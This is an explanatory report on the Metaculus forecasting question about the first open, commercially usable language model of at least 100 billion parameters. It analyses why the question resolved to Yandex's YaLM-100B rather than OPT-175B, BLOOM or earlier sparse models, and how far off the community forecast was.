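# The Metaculus question on the first open release of a 100-billion-parameter language model

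## What the question asked and what forecasters expected

The Metaculus question on the first open release of a 100-billion-parameter language model resolved to 23 June 2022, when the Russian technology company Yandex released YaLM-100B. Meta had announced OPT-175B seven weeks earlier, and the research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM afterwards, but the question did not resolve to either of those dates.

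Metaculus is an online platform where users assign probabilities to future events. The site combines their forecasts into one and scores them after the event. On 31 July 2020 the user isinlor (2020) asked there, "When will a language model with at least 100B parameters be open sourced", with the further condition "including for commercial use".

### Parameters, weights and GPT-3

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and their total is the usual measure of its size. The weights are the file of learned values. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, examine its inner workings and train it further. People without the weights depend on the developer for access.

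*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every piece of text), and was still the largest such model when isinlor wrote the question. Brown and colleagues traced the growth of earlier models from 100 million parameters through 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 11 billion to 17 billion. The question's threshold of 100 billion fell between 17 and 175 billion, so in practice it required an open model of GPT-3's class, with some allowance for a smaller replica.

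OpenAI had not published GPT-3's weights. On 11 June 2020 it opened a private beta of an interface (API) through which approved customers could send text to the model and receive text back (OpenAI, 2020). The company gave three reasons. Sales of access would fund its research. Models of this size were so costly to run that few outside large companies could have used the weights. OpenAI could also cut off abusive users of the API, whereas it could not take back a model after releasing it.

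OpenAI had previously reversed a decision to withhold a model. In February 2019, it withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, then released smaller versions in stages. In a later comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI said it released the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. It did not do the same with GPT-3, so an open model of this size would have to come from someone else. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI open-source GPT-3 before 2024?* resolved No, with a last community forecast of 1%.

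### Open source, open weights and gated access

In software, "open source" has had a fixed meaning since 1998. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that an open-source licence must meet ten criteria, including free access to the source code, permission to make derived works and no discrimination against groups or fields of use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, has since written one for AI. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

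Many models that people call open source fall short of this. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence allows. Meta called LLaMA-2 open source, for example, although its licence barred commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other language models on its output. Use-restricted licences of this kind permit use, often including commercial use, but rule out listed purposes. Gated access is narrower still, with the developer sending the weights only to applicants it approves.

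The loose sense is common even in careful writing. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* applies "open-source" to any model the public can get for free, on the grounds that most people now use the term that way. A reader in 2020 could reasonably have taken isinlor's phrase in either sense.

### The record and the four tests

The question drew 56 forecasters and 17 comments. The archived page preserves its title, dates, median forecast and result, but not the resolution criteria, the background text, the comments or the name of the model that settled it. This report therefore identifies the model as YaLM-100B because the dates match, and the tests below are based on the title. This is a limitation because Metaculus resolves questions by the written criteria wherever it can, and these may have contained conditions that the title lacks.

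| Event | Date | Days from the close of forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Question opened | 31 July 2020 | −242 |
| Forecasting closed | 30 March 2021 | 0 |
| Community's median date | 8 December 2021 | 253 |
| Date to which the question resolved | 23 June 2022 | 450 |
| Metaculus resolved the question | 6 November 2022 | 586 |

The last two rows differ because a "when" question on Metaculus resolves to the date the event met the criteria, even if the administrators decide later. Here they took 136 days to decide.

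The question's title sets four conditions: the release must be a language model, have at least 100 billion parameters, be open sourced by its developer, and allow commercial use.

The requirement that the model be a language model is easy to apply. It excludes systems built for images or games, but does not specify a language or a standard of quality.

Size is also simple to check for a dense model, because its total parameter count is a fair guide to the computing needed to train and run it. Size is harder to judge for a mixture-of-experts (sparse) model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each piece of text. Such a model can exceed 100 billion parameters in total while needing far less computing than GPT-3, and the question's title does not exclude it.

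"Open sourced" must at least mean that the public can obtain the weights. If a developer publishes only the training code, everyone else still has to pay for a training run to get a model. Gated access doesn't count as open sourcing on any ordinary reading, because the developer still decides who gets the model.

The commercial condition suggests that isinlor meant "open sourced" in the looser sense and added the condition to rule out licences for research only. Under the strict definition it would be redundant, since an open-source licence cannot exclude business use. A model whose licence permits commercial use but forbids certain other uses would qualify only under the looser sense.

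### The forecast and its error

Forecasters answer a date question by drawing a curve that spreads probability over a range of dates. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% probability of having happened, and the 25th and 75th percentiles are the dates by which that probability reaches 25% and 75%. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a "Community Prediction", giving more weight to recent forecasts, and summarises it by its median.

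The community's median forecast for this question was 8 December 2021, which was 197 days too early. People could revise their forecasts until 30 March 2021. On that date, the median implied a wait of 253 days, but the actual wait was 450 days, or 1.78 times as long.

Forecasting probably closed that early because Metaculus used to advise authors to close a question between half and two thirds of the way from its opening to its expected resolution, for reasons related to the scoring system at the time. Forecasters therefore couldn't respond to the delays and releases of the following fifteen months. Some of the forecasts may have been older still, because a forecast on Metaculus stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, so the median may not represent what 56 people believed in March 2021.

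A forecast whose median misses by 197 days may be good or bad. Half of the probability lies after the median by definition, so a late result is not surprising in itself. The quality of the forecast depends on how much probability the community had placed on a date as late as June 2022, which in turn depends on the spread of the curve.

Two forecasts with the same median can give very different chances of a release as late as the actual one, which came on 23 June 2022, 450 days after the question closed. Suppose two hypothetical forecasters both put the median at 253 days after the close. The first thinks the release is equally likely on any given day, provided that it has not happened yet. This forecast gives a chance of 2 to the power of −450/253, or about 29%, that the wait exceeds 450 days, and its middle half, from 105 to 506 days, includes the actual date. The second forecaster uses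 a normal (bell-shaped) curve with its middle half within 50 days of the median on either side, which gives a chance of only about 0.4% for a date that late.

The archived page does not give the community's range for this question. It shows one for a similar question that was still open, about models that can take in 5 million tokens (word fragments) at once. The median for that question was 30 January 2026, and the range ran from April 2025 to September 2027. A range that wide around December 2021 would have easily included the actual result.

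The question's date range may also have made the median forecast earlier. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus note that all older questions on the site had closed bounds, so forecasters could not assign probability outside a fixed range of dates. If this question was one of them, anyone who thought such a release might take ten years, or never come, had to move that probability to earlier dates.

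Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes many questions, so even the full curve for this one would not establish whether the community was well calibrated. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns against reading much into the score on any single question. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred examined 88 resolved AI questions that asked for a date or a number, and scored each forecast's whole distribution on a scale where 0 is perfect. The Community Prediction averaged 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat guess across the permitted range. Forecasters on the site therefore had skill on questions of this type.

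### What forecasters could see before the close

The most relevant public information was a plan by EleutherAI, a volunteer group of researchers that had formed on Discord, to build an open GPT-3. Early in 2021 VentureBeat reported that the group aimed to release the code and weights of a similar model "as soon as August". EleutherAI expected the weights to take up 350 to 700 gigabytes, exactly what 175 billion parameters need at two or four bytes each, so the group was aiming at GPT-3's full size.

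EleutherAI started with chips that Google lent to researchers, but concluded that training a model of this size on them would take two years or more. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, then offered its own machines for free in return for an open model that its customers could use. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, described the aim as "an open source GPT-3 for everyone to use". If EleutherAI had succeeded, the model would have met all four tests.

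The community's median was about four months after the August target, which is roughly what a forecaster would predict if they believed in the plan and allowed for some delay. The comments are missing, so this explanation is a guess, but no other public project at the time seems to have been as far along.

The delay was much longer, and the model much smaller. On 9 February 2022, two months after the median date, EleutherAI (2022) released GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters. The work had taken a year, including months of shipping delays caused by the chip shortage, as well as technical problems and debugging. The model was released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, so it met every condition except size, having only a fifth of the required parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they trained it on twelve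 servers with eight graphics processors each. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would have needed about five times as much computing.

Forecasters who looked only at how fast others were catching up with OpenAI had good reason to expect an early date. In a post defending its project, EleutherAI cited an OpenAI estimate that the company's lead over imitators was about six months at best. The group argued that the GPT-3 paper had already revealed the main secret, that the method worked, and that well-funded organisations could now follow it. Many did, and by April 2022, according to Black and colleagues, nearly a dozen models were more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, or above 150 billion parameters.

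Almost none of this brought an open release closer. Black and colleagues found that large organisations owned nearly all large models and either sold access through an interface, granted it on request or gave outsiders no access. To their knowledge, their own model was still the largest dense model of GPT-3's general type that anyone could download. EleutherAI was willing to give away a model of 100 billion parameters but lacked the computing power to train one. Most of the organisations that had enough computing power did not release their weights.

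## Yandex's YaLM-100B and the larger sparse models before it

Yandex, best known for its search engine, announced on 23 June 2022 that anyone could use YaLM-100B, a model of the same general type as GPT-3. According to Reuters' *Russia's Yandex opens public access to AI large language model* (2022), Yandex claimed that the model had more parameters than any other "GPT-like" open-source model whose licence allowed commercial use. The claim is close to the wording of isinlor's question.

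Ecosyste.ms' *yalm-100b*, an entry in an index of open-source software, reproduces Yandex's README, the file that introduces the release. Yandex trained the model for about 65 days on 800 of Nvidia's A100 chips, more than eight times as many as EleutherAI had for GPT-NeoX-20B. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. About three quarters of the text was Russian, mostly web pages from Yandex's search index that the company had filtered from roughly 100 terabytes down to 1. The remaining quarter was the Pile, an English dataset from EleutherAI, which had not managed to train an open model of this size itself.

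According to Silicon Republic's *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model*, Yandex justified the release by arguing that only major companies have access to large language models, because training one takes millions of dollars and years of work, and that research could slow down unless those companies shared them.

### YaLM-100B and the four tests

The only evidence linking YaLM-100B to isinlor's question is the date, which matches exactly. Yandex's citation file gives the model's release date as 23 June 2022. The other notable release that week, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta on 22 June, was too small to qualify.

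YaLM-100B clearly meets the language-model criterion, since it is designed to generate and process text. Working mainly in Russian does not disqualify it.

The size test requires a calculation, because developers round the numbers in their models' names and "100B" could stand for 98 billion. YaLM-100B has 80 identically shaped layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates the words of a passage to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The model represents each token as a list of 10,240 numbers, and the attention part consists of four square grids of parameters, each 10,240 on a side. The feed-forward part has an inner width of 27,308 and uses a design called GEGLU, which needs three grids instead of the usual two.

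| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4 × 10,240 × 10,240 | 0.419 billion |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 10,240 × 27,308 | 0.839 billion |
| All 80 layers | 80 × 1.258 billion | 100.67 billion |
| Vocabulary table | 128,000 × 2,048 | 0.26 billion |
| Total, without minor terms | | 100.93 billion |

The model therefore exceeds the threshold by just under 1%, and its layers alone are enough to reach it. Counting only two feed-forward grids in each layer, instead of three, would give about 79 billion parameters. The download size supports the higher figure. At two bytes each, 100.93 billion parameters take up about 202 gigabytes, and Yandex advises users to have 200 gigabytes of disk space free.

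YaLM-100B also counts as open sourced, even in the strict sense. Yandex published it under Apache 2.0, the same licence that EleutherAI chose for GPT-NeoX-20B, so a company could run, modify and sell it. Anyone could download the weights without applying. The code in the repository is a stock example from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library with small changes for running the model. Yandex did not include its training code, so the training could not be repeated from the published files. This probably does not matter, since the title specifies only an open-sourced model.

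According to the README, the licence "permits both research and commercial use". Few businesses could run the model on their own machines, because it needs about 200 gigabytes of graphics memory. Yandex tested it on four A100 chips with 80 gigabytes each and on eight older V100 chips with 32 gigabytes each.

### When the weights became available

The files do not all date from 23 June. Ecosyste.ms' *YaLM 100B* lists Yandex's repository on the code-hosting site GitHub as created on the afternoon of 22 June, though Yandex may have kept it private until the announcement. According to the change log of Yandex's *yalm-100b* (2022), the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Yandex opened the page on 23 June, added records of the training run on 25 June and uploaded the weights only on 26 June.

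The Hugging Face upload came after the day to which the question resolved, but Yandex also offered its own download. The GitHub repository is 304 kilobytes, far too small to hold the weights, and contains a script that fetches them from elsewhere. An early copy of the repository, *YaLM 100B*, already includes the script and does not mention Hugging Face, which Yandex later added to the instructions as "another option". This suggests that the company's own download came first. Silicon Republic also reported on 24 June, two days before the Hugging Face upload, that Yandex had published the model on GitHub.

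This evidence makes it likely, but does not prove, that people could download the weights on 23 June. The early copy has no date, and Silicon Republic may have relied on Yandex's announcement without trying the script. The difference matters little, because a release on 26 June would make the community's median 200 days too early instead of 197 and would still precede BLOOM.

### Earlier sparse models from Meta and Google

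Meta and Google had both trained much larger sparse models before YaLM-100B. The question's title does not rule out sparse models, so either company may have met its wording first by releasing one.

*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, by Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, described Meta models with 207 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. The paper appeared in December 2021, the month of the community's median forecast. If Meta released the weights that month on terms that allowed commercial use, the forecast was off by at most 23 days.

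The terms of Meta's release are unclear. Artetxe and colleagues write in their abstract that their code and models are publicly available "for research use". FAIR, Meta's AI research group, was more restrictive in the 1.1-trillion-parameter model's model card, a short document on its purpose and limits. There FAIR lists the intended use as "For research purposes only" and gives reproducing test results as an example. But Meta distributed the models through fairseq, its library of language-processing code, which is generally under the MIT licence. That licence permits commercial use, and fairseq's notice extends it to pre-trained models.

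A company that wanted to sell a product based on one of these models could argue that the MIT licence permits this and that the model card only describes what the researchers intended. Meta could reply that its statement about these models overrides a general notice written for the whole library. Meta's reading fits the question better, because isinlor asked for a model open sourced "including for commercial use", and Meta describes these models as for research only.

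Meta's publicity gives this reading some support. Reuters reported that when Meta released its 66-billion-parameter model on 22 June 2022, it called the model the largest unrestricted, open-sourced AI model to date. Meta could not have said so if it regarded its 207-billion and 1.1-trillion-parameter models as unrestricted and open source, though it may have had only dense models in mind.

It is also uncertain when the public could first download Meta's sparse models. The offer of the models appears in the paper's October 2022 revision, but neither the revision nor the model card gives a date for the files. They may have been available in December 2021 or only later.

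Google's candidate, Switch-C, is larger still, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and its licence is clearer. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Switch Transformers C* lists it as a language model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which YaLM-100B also uses. Google trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, whereas GPT-3 and YaLM-100B learned to continue a passage. Hugging Face warns that the model is not "ready-to-use" for practical tasks and suggests that users train it further. The question's title does not require a model to be useful as released, so Switch-C would pass all four tests if its weights were public early enough.

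It is uncertain whether Switch-C's weights were publicly available before YaLM-100B's. The model's Hugging Face card recommends FLAN-T5, which Google released in October 2022, so at least that part of the card is later than YaLM-100B. The card also links to Google's original files, which may be older, but gives no date for them. Analytics India Magazine reported that researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, "open-sourced" the Switch Transformer in early 2021, but this could refer to the code alone. The same article says Meta had open-sourced OPT-175B, whose weights Meta gave only to approved researchers, so the magazine's use of the term doesn't prove that anyone could download Switch-C.

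Metaculus's decision does not resolve the uncertainty either. Its administrators chose 23 June when they settled the question in November 2022, although the paper by Artetxe and colleagues had been public for almost a year. They may have examined the sparse models and rejected them because of their terms or release dates, or they may not have considered them. The question would have been easier to resolve if its title had included the word "dense", which Metaculus uses in another question, about models of 100 trillion parameters.

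### Why total size overstates a sparse model

Sparse models use only some of their parameters on each token, which is a good reason to exclude them from a question about catching up with GPT-3. In the mixture-of-experts models that Artetxe and colleagues trained, every second layer has 512 feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only two of them.

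The experts account for almost all of the 1.1 trillion parameters. The model has 32 layers, 16 of which contain experts, and it represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. With a conventional feed-forward design, each expert has about 134 million parameters, so 16 layers of 512 experts come to about 1.1 trillion. The model uses about 8.6 billion parameters for each token, less than 1% of the total. By the same calculation, the 207-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 billion. Counting only the parameters used for each token, both models are far below the question's threshold of 100 billion.

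The same gap appears in training compute. Artetxe and colleagues estimated it in ZFLOPs, units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations, for training runs of 300 billion tokens. YaLM-100B was also trained on 300 billion tokens, so scaling their GPT-3 figure by parameter count gives a rough estimate for it.

| Model | Type | Total parameters | Training computation (ZFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's smaller sparse model | Sparse | 207 billion | 4.53 |
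| Meta's dense model for comparison | Dense | 6.7 billion | 17.12 |
| Meta's larger sparse model | Sparse | 1.1 trillion | 22.27 |
| YaLM-100B | Dense | 101 billion | about 250 (estimate) |
| GPT-3 | Dense | 175 billion | 430.17 |

Meta's 1.1-trillion-parameter model has more than six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a nineteenth of the computation to train, only 30% more than an ordinary model with 6.7 billion parameters. YaLM-100B took about eleven times as much computation as Meta's model. The ratio is similar in chip-days. Yandex used 800 chips for 65 days, or 52,000 chip-days, while Artetxe and colleagues put their largest training runs at around 5,000.

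Artetxe and colleagues found that, with modest amounts of computation, a sparse model could match a dense one trained with about four times as much, but the advantage shrank as the models grew. Even with the full fourfold advantage, the 1.1-trillion-parameter model would only equal a dense model trained with about 89 ZFLOPs, a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3. The advantage also did not extend to fine-tuning, in which users train a finished model further on their own examples. Businesses often want a model's weights so that they can fine-tune it.

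Total size still roughly indicates how much memory a model needs. The router may choose any expert for the next token, so users normally keep all of them in memory. Switch-C takes up 3.1 terabytes, enough to fill 39 A100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, whereas YaLM-100B runs on four. A sparse model with over 100 billion parameters can therefore take little compute to train for its size and still be too big for most people to run.

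### A threshold of capability

In 2022 research for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier asked which models resembling GPT-3 people could download. Cottier found that anyone could download BLOOM, which BigScience released in July 2022, and was 80% confident that no other "GPT-3-like" model had been widely available for download before that month.

That judgement appears to conflict with YaLM-100B's release in June, but Cottier listed the model in a footnote as a possible exception, guessing that it performed worse than GPT-3 because it had only 100 billion parameters. Cottier also based the 80% figure on skimming the papers and announcements of similar models, on the fact that none of the experts consulted had mentioned another candidate, and on Black and colleagues' statement about GPT-NeoX-20B's rank among downloadable models. That statement covered only dense models, so it doesn't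 indicate whether Meta's or Google's sparse models were already available.

Cottier did not test YaLM-100B, and Yandex's README gives no benchmark scores that would settle the point. The guess is plausible for English text, and size is not the only reason. Only about 75 billion of the model's 300 billion training tokens came from the English dataset, whereas GPT-3's training text was 93% English by word count. YaLM-100B can also process only 1,024 tokens at once, half as many as GPT-3.

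YaLM-100B could well outperform GPT-3 in Russian. It was trained on about 225 billion tokens of Russian, while all languages other than English made up 7% of GPT-3's training text, or roughly 21 billion tokens. A question that required an open model "as capable as GPT-3" would have needed to specify the tests and the language.

Which model came first depends on the criterion. If sparse models count, Meta's or Google's may have been first, depending on when the weights were released and, in Meta's case, on the licence. If only dense models count, YaLM-100B was first, on 23 June 2022. BLOOM, released a few weeks later, was first by Cottier's standard of similarity to GPT-3, provided that its licence satisfies the question's other conditions.

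## Why OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B did not settle the question

Meta announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022. The model was as large as GPT-3, but Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved and barred commercial use. BigScience released BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, on 12 July. Anyone could download BLOOM and businesses could use it for most purposes, but it came 19 days after YaLM-100B.

### What Meta released and to whom

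Meta designed OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformers), a family of dense language models, to match GPT-3. The largest, OPT-175B, has 96 layers and represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. With a conventional feed-forward design, that comes to 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters, before counting the vocabulary table. This is well above the question's 100-billion threshold.

Meta AI's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), offered everyone seven smaller models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Meta also published its code and its staff's daily logbook of the training. Anyone who wanted the largest model had to apply. Meta would grant access to academic researchers; people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia; and those in industry research laboratories (Zhang, Roller and colleagues,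 *OPT*, 2022). These groups did not include companies that only wanted to build a product.

Meta screened each request by hand before sending a download link. It gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at a university or research laboratory, and described their research plans in detail. According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access by 26 July. Meta had granted it to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research laboratories.

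Cottier used the number of language-processing researchers at top universities to estimate that about 1,000 people were eligible, with a 90% interval from 200 to 3,000, and that Meta could approve all of them within a year. Meta's figures suggest that 1,000 was too low, because 668 entities had access after only twelve weeks and many of them probably had several users. Even so, OPT-175B was available to a few thousand specialists at most.

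### The OPT licence

The licence was a second obstacle. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allows use "solely for your non-commercial research purposes" and forbids "any commercial or production purposes". The ban also covers data that the model produces, so a company cannot use its output commercially either. Meta can end the licence at any time by giving notice. Because of the ban on commercial use, OPT-175B fails the commercial test however one reads "open sourced".

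Approving applicants one by one would have done little to restrict access to the weights if Meta had licensed them under Apache 2.0, because the first recipient could lawfully have published them. Under the actual terms, recipients could distribute copies for non-commercial research but could not transfer or sublicense their rights. Cottier found it unclear whether passing the weights on would breach the licence. Cottier knew of no recipient who had published them, but was only 60% confident that none had.

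The newsletter article *GPT-Free* called the whole OPT family "open source" in its headline. A forecaster who used the term this loosely could have counted OPT-175B as open source, but isinlor's commercial condition would still have excluded it.

### OPT-66B

Meta's next release was OPT-66B, on 22 June 2022. Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* explained that people could download it without requesting access. The model was about a third below the question's 100-billion-parameter threshold and probably failed the commercial test too, because Meta had stated in May that the OPT-175B licence covered all its pre-trained OPT models.

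The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) had reported in May that the licence of the OPT models ruled out commercial use. When Meta called OPT-66B unrestricted, it therefore evidently meant only that nobody had to apply for access. That description is weak evidence about the licence of Meta's larger sparse models.

Some records of OPT-66B are dated 23 June, the date to which isinlor's question resolved. Weights & Biases published its post under that date, and the commit history at Hugging Face (2022) begins on the same day, although the weights followed on 24 June. The match is a coincidence, because OPT-66B has only 66 billion parameters and the question required 100 billion.

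### Two forecasts about OPT's weights

Metaculus users treated OPT-175B as not yet public. On 5 May 2022, two days after the announcement, Metaculus opened two questions about "the 175B parameter model". *Will Facebook decide to make the weights of the 175B parameter model* (2022) concerned a voluntary release before 2023 and had 68 forecasters. *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) concerned a leak or hack by 2023 and had 57. Both ended with a community forecast of 1% and resolved No.

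The final forecast of 1% is less informative than it looks, because forecasters could update until 1 January 2023, when almost no time remained for either event. The community seems to have been less certain earlier. Metaculus's baseline score compares a forecast with a 50% guess and averages the result over the time the question is open. A constant forecast of 1% would have earned about 99 points on a question that resolved No, but the community earned only about 72 on each question, the same as a constant forecast of 17% or 18%.

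The resolution of the first question is better evidence. Metaculus decided that Meta had not made the weights publicly available in 2022, although hundreds of institutions had received them by July. The archived page omits the resolution criteria, so the decision may have depended on a definition they contained. But if the administrators took a similar view of "open sourced", the restriction on access alone would have excluded OPT-175B from isinlor's question.

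### How BigScience built and released BLOOM

BigScience set out to give the public a large language model, starting with a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French government-funded supercomputer. Hugging Face and French language-processing researchers started the work, and more than 1,200 people eventually registered as participants (Le Scao, Fan et al., *BLOOM*, 2022). BLOOM is a dense model with 176.2 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. BigScience trained it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

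The group had earlier experimented with models of 104 billion parameters, which would have been just large enough for the question. Those runs used Nvidia's older V100 chips and became numerically unstable, and training could not recover. Le Scao and colleagues suspected the 16-bit number format, whose narrow range can cause overflows. BigScience later obtained newer A100 chips, which support a format with a wider range, and switching to that format solved the problem. The final run used 384 A100s and lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022.

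BLOOM was released on 12 July 2022. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), published that day, contains the words "Today, we release BLOOM". Weights & Biases' *BLOOM*, a news post created on 12 July, also dates the release to that day. The model card gave 11 July, but only as an estimate, as Hugging Face's *Add link to license article and FAQ* shows.

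Anyone could download BLOOM's weights without applying. Cottier put their size at 329 gigabytes, about what 176.2 billion parameters take up at two bytes each if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes. Running the model was harder. Cottier estimated that 5,000 people in the world could do so independently, with a 90% interval from 100 to 45,000, by renting a server with eight A100 chips for about $10 an hour. One reader had run Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, with only about five hours and $10, and thought Cottier's figure was a serious underestimate. Either way, the obstacles were skill and money, and neither counts against BLOOM under isinlor's title.

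### BLOOM's Responsible AI Licence

BigScience released BLOOM's source code under Apache 2.0 but wrote a new licence for the weights, the BigScience Responsible AI License (RAIL). The licence, dated 19 May 2022, grants everyone a free, perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the model (BigScience, 2022). Users may sell the model or host it as a service, but they must not use it for any of 13 listed purposes and must include the same restrictions in any agreement under which they pass it on.

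Several of the listed purposes are illegal or harmful, such as exploiting minors and harassing people, but the list also covers some ordinary commercial work. Users may not have BLOOM give medical advice, interpret medical results, or generate information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. They also may not publish its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. A company could therefore sell a translation service based on BLOOM, but not a tool that explains blood tests to patients.

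On the plain reading of isinlor's title, BLOOM passes all four tests. It is a language model, it is large enough, the public could download it, and its licence permits commercial use. In *bigscience BLOOM is a non-commercial model??*, Louis-P asked whether businesses were barred from using the model. A BigScience member replied that the licence did not exclude commercial applications in general, though it might prohibit specific ones. The newsletter article *Large Language Models Unbound* called BLOOM "the biggest open source language model to date". On this reading, BLOOM did not settle the question only because YaLM-100B had been released earlier.

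On the strict reading, BLOOM would not have qualified even if it had come first. Its licence bans use for medical advice, which breaks the sixth criterion in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, the rule against excluding fields of use. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes such licences, agrees that they are not open source under this definition. It calls them "open" because they permit reuse, adaptation and commercial use outside the restricted cases.

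The Open Source Initiative later reviewed BLOOM against its 2024 definition of open source AI and placed it among models that "would pass if they changed their license". YaLM-100B's Apache licence does not restrict use, but the definition also requires the complete training code, which Yandex did not publish. The definition would therefore have excluded both models, but Metaculus could not have applied it in 2022.

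BigScience explains its departure from open-source terms in the preamble to the licence. It argues that language models can harm the public, for example through racial discrimination or the mishandling of sensitive information, and that developers should try to protect people from inappropriate uses. The group also wanted open access, since only a few companies could build such models. Le Scao and colleagues add that they based the restrictions partly on the limitations in BLOOM's model card. The ban on medical advice, for example, can be read as a legally binding warning about what the model does badly.

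Critics doubt that such restrictions work. *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an essay on the Open Source Initiative's site, cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argued that they are ineffective. It also lists enforcement and the proliferation of licences as concerns. A licence is unlikely to deter someone who wants to spread disinformation, and BigScience cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. The RAIL Initiative replies that a developer can contact the offender, ask a hosting site to remove an offending model or go to court. These remedies are most useful against businesses and public releases, where the misuse is visible.

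The plain reading fits isinlor's title better because of the added commercial condition. The resolution does not confirm this, because YaLM-100B came first on both readings and Metaculus did not have to choose. If Yandex had released its model three weeks later, the administrators would have had to decide whether a licence that forbade 13 uses qualified.

### Dates under other wordings

If isinlor had asked when the weights of such a model would be available to researchers, OPT-175B would have settled the question on 3 May 2022, assuming that opening applications was enough. Meta approved applicants gradually, so if the question had required an outside researcher to have received the weights, it could have resolved somewhat later.

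A question about weights that anyone could download would have resolved to 23 June, when Yandex released YaLM-100B. The date would have been the same without the commercial condition, because OPT-175B was still gated and OPT-66B was too small.

A question about matching GPT-3 would have needed a margin of error. Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks without giving it worked examples. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, and results on the other three were erratic for both families of models. Cottier calculated that OPT-175B was two percentage points less accurate than GPT-3 on average. BLOOM and OPT-175B both averaged about 47% on the tasks for which BigScience published results for both. Cottier therefore guessed that BLOOM was also about two points behind GPT-3, with a 90% interval from one to ten points.

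Requiring a model to match or exceed GPT-3's average would therefore probably have excluded both OPT-175B and BLOOM. If a model could fall a few points short, OPT-175B would have qualified on 3 May if gated access counted, and BLOOM on 12 July if it did not. The table below gives the dates for dense models.

| Wording | First model to qualify | Date | Days after the community's median |
|---|---|---|---|
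| Weights available to approved researchers | OPT-175B | 3 May 2022 | 146 |
| Close to GPT-3, gated access allowed | OPT-175B | 3 May 2022 | 146 |
| Weights downloadable by anyone | YaLM-100B | 23 June 2022 | 197 |
| Close to GPT-3, weights downloadable by anyone | BLOOM | 12 July 2022 | 216 |

Switching between these wordings changes the date by at most 70 days, and the community's median is at least 146 days too early under all of them.

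Counting sparse models could change the first and third rows. The June 2022 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper lists Meta's sparse models as already released, so the weights were available by then. If Meta had released them in December 2021, a question about access for researchers, or about downloads on any terms, could have resolved within weeks of the community's median date.

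## How later questions about open models were worded and resolved

Later forecasting questions about large and open models had different targets, either a far larger size, the capability of a named model, or a place at the frontier. The archived Metaculus pages for these questions, like the one for isinlor's, give titles, forecasts and results but not the resolution criteria, so the explanations below of those results are inferences.

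### Size: 100 trillion parameters

Matthew_Barnett (2020) set a threshold a thousand times higher than isinlor's in *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?*, and the model did not have to be open or process language. The last forecast from the question's 203 forecasters was 90%, and Metaculus resolved it Yes on 28 March 2022, almost four years before the deadline.

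A sparse model probably triggered that result. In January 2023, Metaculus opened a nearly identical question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), with the same threshold and deadline. If a dense model had already passed the threshold, the new question would have had an answer on the day it opened.

Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, seem either not to have known of the model or not to have accepted it. In the comments on the question *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists by the end of 2025*, one user put the public record at 10 trillion parameters. Another, writing about a year and a half before the deadline, asked why traders thought 100 trillion was feasible at all. A third proposed merging 1,400 copies of Meta's Llama 2 into one sparse model and training it a little further, and was told that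 this would count if the total reached 100 trillion. The total would be 98 trillion with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so about 30 more copies would be needed.

The community forecast on the dense-model question was 28% in an early copy of the page and 15% by autumn 2025. The question was due on 1 January 2026 and presumably resolved No, since no developer is known to have announced a dense model near that size.

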